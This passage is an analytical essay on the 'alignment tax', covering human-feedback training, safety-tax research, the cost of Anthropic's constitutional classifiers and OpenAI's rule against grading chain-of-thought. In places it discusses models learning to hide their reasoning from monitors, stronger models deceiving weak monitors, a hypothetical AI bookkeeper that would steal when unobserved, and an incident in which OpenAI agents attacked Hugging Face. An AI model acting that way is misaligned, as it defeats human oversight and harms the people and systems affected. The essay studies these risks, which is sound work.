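In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws that would impose an initial waiting period of 60–90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help build its next leading models, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the period. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, though he didn't specify the levels. A few hours after he published the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI could become.

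If such a law applied to every serious rival, a 90-day wait would be evidence only about Christiano's other prediction, that society can cope with moderate costs by coordinating.

### A restraint with no planned end

OpenAI also follows a training rule that, unlike a pause, it has no plan to lift. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI tries not to show that reasoning to the automated graders that score the models' work during reinforcement learning. If a model were rewarded for reasoning that looked good, it might learn to hide its actual reasoning, and people monitoring what it writes would be less likely to notice a dangerous plan.

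The rule is hard to follow perfectly. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of some models it had already released, according to *AI News*. OpenAI found no clear sign that those models had become harder to monitor. Anthropic has a similar rule and found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally broken it. It traced the problem to software errors and added technical protections.

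Nobody outside the companies knows how much this restraint puts them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage may be almost zero, in which case the restraint fits both the forecast and the design constraint. But it rules out a training technique, and Christiano warned that researchers can't tell in advance how large a disadvantage such a ban will become. If a rival began grading its models' reasoning and they became much better as a result, OpenAI would have to either drop the rule or fall behind.

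## What would count as success for the design constraint

Christiano's advice to look for alignment methods that cost almost nothing can't earn a Brier score, but people can still judge whether it was good advice. They can ask:

- Did anyone find methods that meet the standard?
- Did researchers find them because they were aiming at it?
- Do the methods align AI systems, or only make them agreeable?
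- Would researchers have done better with a different aim?

The question about a different aim is the hardest, because answering it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who look for a nearly free method have a 30% chance of finding one that every developer adopts, and otherwise find nothing. If they look for any method that works, they have a 90% chance of finding one that adds 50% to costs, and society has a 60% chance of coping with the added cost. Looking for any method that works then succeeds 54% of the time, so researchers who look for a nearly free method and find one have been lucky, and their success doesn't show that they chose the right aim.

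Training from human feedback is the best case to examine, because it has a long record and Christiano helped to develop it.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In June 2017, four months after Christiano asked for competitive methods, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them a score. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a predicted reward, and the program practised to earn as much of that reward as it could. If the clips' total rewards were r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first was

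e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%.

The main obstacle was the amount of human time required. These programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically judge. Because the network supplied most of the judgments, people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the human effort by roughly a factor of 1,000.

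With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched robots that had trained on the real score. With 5,500 comparisons, the programs playing Atari games matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The method was most useful where nobody had a score to give the program. For example, a hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

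This was much cheaper than earlier training from human feedback, but it wasn't yet competitive by Christiano's standard. An Atari run used about $25 of computation and, at the American minimum wage, about $36 of human labour. A developer who already had a usable score could skip the labour, so using human feedback instead cost about 2.4 times as much. The paper's long-run goal applied the design constraint to this one technique, by making learning a task from preferences "no more difficult than learning it from a programmatic reward signal".

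People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they gave it all at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on forever.

Christiano and Leike were also among the researchers who applied the idea to language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

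1. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that the contractors had written. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored its answers.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was first given some examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

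The losses on standard tests that Leike mentioned were in reading comprehension, choosing a sensible continuation, and translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues tried mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training, and also tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. The stronger penalty noticeably lowered the reward model's scores for the answers and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores. With the mixed training, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on the continuation test but still lagged on reading comprehension and translation.

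The final round of training for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, which added about 1.6% to the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for one day.) The 1.6% leaves out the contractors, the researchers and the experiments, which is why Leike's guess for the whole project was higher, at 5–20%.

### Whether the aim made the difference

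There is good evidence that these researchers were trying to keep the alignment tax low. The 2017 paper listed economical use of human feedback as one of its four requirements. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and that they wanted to avoid giving people a reason to use unaligned models. In other words, they used Christiano's forecast as a premise in choosing their method.

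It is less clear that the aim was necessary. Other researchers had trained programs from human ratings for years before 2017, but on much simpler tasks. The 2017 paper reduced the amount of human feedback needed enough to make it practical for the most advanced reinforcement learning of the time, so the aim probably did matter there.

InstructGPT is a weaker case. OpenAI was selling access to a language model that often ignored what customers asked for, and any company in that position would want to fix it. Google trained LaMDA at about the same time, also using human data to make its conversations helpful and safe, but without reinforcement learning. If nobody had worried about alignment, companies would probably still have found some cheap way to make chatbots follow instructions. They might have put less effort into recovering the lost reading and translation scores, though customers who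 needed those skills would have complained.

### Costs that changed with size

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the loss of ability depended on a model's size. They started by placing a 4,600-word prompt before every task, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse, presumably because it confused them, but it made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, it caused a small loss that didn't depend much on size. The format of the Lambada questions affected the scores far more than the prompt did.

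A long prompt also takes up memory and computation every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues largely removed this overhead by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Contractors still slightly preferred the real prompt, choosing it about 53% of the time. The example is useful for the design constraint because one round of training replaced most of the computation that the prompt would have added to every use.

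*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with more thorough training. Small models suffered "severe" losses on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before the training when they answered without examples, and equally well when they were shown some. Models already specialized in programming also improved at it.

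Bai and colleagues warned that anyone who had studied only small models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones. The same caution applies to the much more capable models of 2026, since a performance loss that disappears at 52 billion parameters could return when models learn new skills or need stricter training. Askell and colleagues had made a related point, that the small performance loss from their prompt didn't mean stronger methods would cause none.

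The trade-off between safety and ability returned with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers first trained a model to reason, which made it better at solving problems but less safe. They then gave it safety training, which made it safe again but worse at reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the model in these experiments lost more general ability as it became safer.

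*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss exactly. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the safety tax is J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if the score didn't fall. A model that solved 80 of 100 problems before the training and 74 afterwards has a safety tax of 6 points.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts to reduce the loss. In one, researchers left the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. In another, they found that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. The 2025 survey reported that similar methods had helped with earlier language models, but that a slight loss remained.

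These later papers don't contradict the results of 2021 and 2022, because they concern a different ability and a different order of training. They do show that when developers change how they build AI, somebody has to check again whether an alignment method barely reduces a model's abilities.

### Aligned or only agreeable

Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people like, which could include misleading ones. For example, Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its answer was that there is no clear answer, followed by several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. The researchers chose the question to show a weakness, and GPT-3's answer was no more sensible. But InstructGPT's answer sounds like a careful expert's, which makes it more misleading.

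InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when researchers asked for respectful text, about as much when they gave no such instruction, and much more when they asked for toxic text. The training had mostly made the model better at doing what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

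This was real progress, because doing what people ask is a large part of alignment as Christiano understood it. But it was limited to short answers that a contractor could judge in a few minutes, and even there the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Christiano had explained in 2017 why this might not be enough. People could train an AI to produce city plans that sound good to them, but they had no obvious way to train one to produce plans that were better than people could recognize without spending billions of dollars trying the plans out.

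Leike expected the same difficulty in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where he predicted that the techniques behind InstructGPT would at some point stop working on more capable models, and that people would need AI help to judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. OpenAI had years of experience training models with human feedback by July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Whatever the exact cause, that training hadn't been enough to prevent the attack.

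Human feedback therefore meets the cost part of the design constraint, at least for the chatbots of 2022, but it has aligned models reliably only on work that people can check. Christiano also asked for methods that are secure and keep working as AI improves, and it isn't clear that human feedback meets either requirement.

Whether researchers would have done better with another aim is mostly guesswork. Because training with human feedback was cheap, OpenAI could use it in a product and learn from how customers used that product, which wouldn't have been possible with a method that multiplied costs by ten. But a method that makes AI easier to sell also brings in money that developers can spend on more powerful models. If human feedback brought dangerous AI several years closer while the problem of judging difficult work remained unsolved, researchers might have achieved more by studying expensive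 ways of checking difficult work and worrying about the cost later. No experiment can settle this, but the possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that a popular method is a successful one.

### Whether alignment pays for itself

An optimistic view is that alignment has a negative tax, meaning an aligned model is worth more than an unaligned one even after the extra expense. Leike thought InstructGPT's performance tax was already negative. Bai and colleagues argued that aligned models are easier to use, so there is "little reason" to deploy any other kind. The idea has remained popular, and a September 2024 LessWrong post is titled *The case for a negative alignment tax*.

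Whether the alignment tax is negative depends on which unaligned model is the baseline. These comparisons use a raw model that only predicts text. Christiano's benchmark system is a tougher comparison, because a careless developer can use human feedback too. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a raw model, $300 for one trained only to be helpful, and $290 for one trained to be both helpful and harmless. The aligned model is then worth $190 more than the raw model but $10 less than the helpful-only model, which is what a careless rival would actually sell. The tax should therefore count only the cost of what that rival would leave out, which in this example is the harmlessness training.

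Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful, as such a rival might, and testers found it far easier to get harmful behaviour out of these than out of models trained to be both helpful and harmless. The two goals also conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better, which suggests that making models harmless may sacrifice less helpfulness as they grow.

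Even so, customers can pay for alignment only when they notice it. Imagine two AI bookkeepers that keep perfect accounts. One would transfer the money to itself if it were certain that nobody could stop it. As long as it isn't certain, the two behave identically, so a business has no reason to pay more for the honest one. A weak bookkeeper may never get the chance to steal, so the difference might matter only in much stronger systems. Customer demand therefore gives developers little incentive to remove this kind of flaw.

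Demand could help if someone found a test that revealed which bookkeeper was honest. Insurers might then refuse to cover the dishonest one, and the honest one would sell for more. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may make customers more suspicious of products that merely seem well behaved. But without a test they won't know which product to buy, and their suspicion may only lead developers to advertise their caution more.

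### A safeguard that engineers made cheaper

Customers gain little from a program that stops somebody else from making a biological weapon, and they are annoyed when it blocks their own harmless questions. A developer that wants such a program therefore has a strong reason to keep its running costs low and to limit how often it blocks harmless questions. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the programs described earlier that check requests and answers for dangerous material, are a good example. They are named after a written "constitution" of what the model may and may not help with.

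Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation. A later version used less computation than the prototype, but still increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote that these figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

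Anthropic's researchers first replaced the program that checked requests with one that read the request and the answer together, which increased the classifiers' compute use by about 50%. They then reduced compute use in two ways.

A small classifier examined every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which cost about three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs a third of a unit, and the larger one adds an average of a tenth. The total is 0.43 units, compared with 1 if the larger classifier examined every exchange, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Newer models and better software reduced the cost further.

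Most of the remaining computation came from the first check, so they replaced its small classifier with a "probe", a simple formula that uses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. Exchanges it flags as suspicious go on to a check that uses more.

The published ratios make it possible to estimate the cost at each stage.

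| Version | Reported change in cost | Approximate addition to the model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | | 23.7% |
| Request and answer read together | 50% more than the 2025 system | 36% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5.4 times less than the version above | 7% |
| Probe, then a more expensive check | More than 40 times less than reading everything together | 0.9% |

The final estimate agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the additional compute at roughly 1%. This is about a 24-fold reduction from the 2025 system. The fortyfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues emphasize is relative to their own more compute-intensive intermediate version. These estimates are rough because the versions protected different Claude models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

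Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure is an increase over the model's usual refusal rate, while the second is the share of traffic the new system flagged during a month of trials on a different model.

The classifiers come close to Christiano's standard for cost, and their designers were clearly trying to reduce it. But companies that pay for computation will look for such savings whether or not they have read Christiano, so ordinary thrift would explain this equally well. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, in which a probe passes about 8% of traffic to a language model. The combination does better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

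Nor do the classifiers align anything. They prevent people from misusing a model and leave the model's own aims unchanged.

Anthropic began with an inefficient prototype that worked, and made it efficient later. A researcher who had rejected the prototype for its inefficiency would never have reached the final version. Christiano's advice doesn't require anyone to reject such a prototype, since he was also willing to build on inefficient systems, but a careless reader might do so. For this kind of safeguard, getting it to work first and making it efficient later seems to have been at least as good a rule.

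### Why adoption barely tests the forecast

Developers now routinely use human feedback, and some use classifiers, but this is little evidence of whether they would use an expensive method.

Suppose developers have a 95% chance of adopting a method that adds 1% to costs if Christiano's forecast is right, and a 97% chance if they would pay any price for safety. If they adopt it, someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the forecast's probability from 50% to 49.5%.

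Even the earlier classifiers would have been a poor test of Christiano's forecast, because their 23.7% overhead was still in the range where he thought society might cope. Anthropic could have used them for years without contradicting the forecast, and it would have been only slightly surprising if the company had dropped them.

### Whether the cost share falls as models grow

Christiano's 2017 criterion is that alignment's share of the total cost should fall towards zero. Several published figures are relevant to this criterion, but none of them measures how that share changes.

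| Measurement | Result | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Atari programs, 2017 | Human labour was 59% of the combined cost of labour and computation | It covers one kind of small system |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | The final round of practice added 1.6% to GPT-3's training computation | It covers one size and leaves out people and experiments |
| Anthropic's tests of 2021 and 2022 | The loss of ability shrank or disappeared in larger models on many tests | It measures test scores, not spending |
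| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 to 2026 | The added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1% | Engineers redesigned the system, and the protected models changed |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | It added about 20% to the computation of the monitored work | There is no comparable earlier figure |

The 59%, the 1.6% and the 1% measure the resources used for three different things: teaching a program to play a game, one part of a chatbot's training, and filtering dangerous questions. The drop from 59% to 1% therefore doesn't show how the resources needed for any one of them change as models grow.

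Anthropic's tests of 2021 and 2022 come closest, because the researchers applied the same methods to models of many sizes. The results suggest that one disadvantage of alignment, lost ability, can shrink as models get larger. Leike's remarks about InstructGPT's development cost address another disadvantage, but they are guesses about one model rather than a series.

Monitoring may instead be taking more compute as models improve. When OpenAI released Astra, it began checking for misalignment whenever the model used tools for outside customers, because the model had become more powerful. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI said these checks took significant compute. Probes and smaller classifiers may later make monitoring take little compute, as they did for Anthropic. Their share of the total will fall if they stay the same size while the main model grows, but if a stronger model can deceive a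 weak monitor, the monitor will have to grow too, and its share may stay the same.

Leike also described how losses may compound if each generation of AI helps to align the next and is less efficient because of its own alignment. Suppose alignment makes every generation 20% less productive at alignment research, and each passes the whole loss on to the next. After five generations, the research would proceed at about a third of the speed it would otherwise have reached. A loss that looked tolerable in any one generation would then fail Christiano's criterion badly.

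A falling share wouldn't be enough to show success, because a company can produce one by neglecting alignment. Suppose a company spends $10 million aligning a $100 million model, $40 million aligning a $1 billion model and $150 million aligning a $10 billion model. The share falls from 10% to 4% and then to 1.5%, as Christiano hoped. But if each model is also more likely than the last to deceive its users, the company has merely spent too little. The criterion makes sense only if every model in the series is about equally well aligned, and researchers can't yet measure alignment on work that people can't check.

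The most useful evidence would be one company's records of the staff, computation, delay and lost ability involved in aligning several generations of models, measured the same way each time, along with outside tests of how each model behaves when it has a chance to cheat. It would also help if researchers published their failed attempts to find competitive methods and said whether they stopped because of a clear obstacle or because they ran out of patience. Others could then begin to judge whether Christiano's aim was worth the effort. Successful methods are the ones that get published and used in products, so the published record will make the search look more fruitful than it was.
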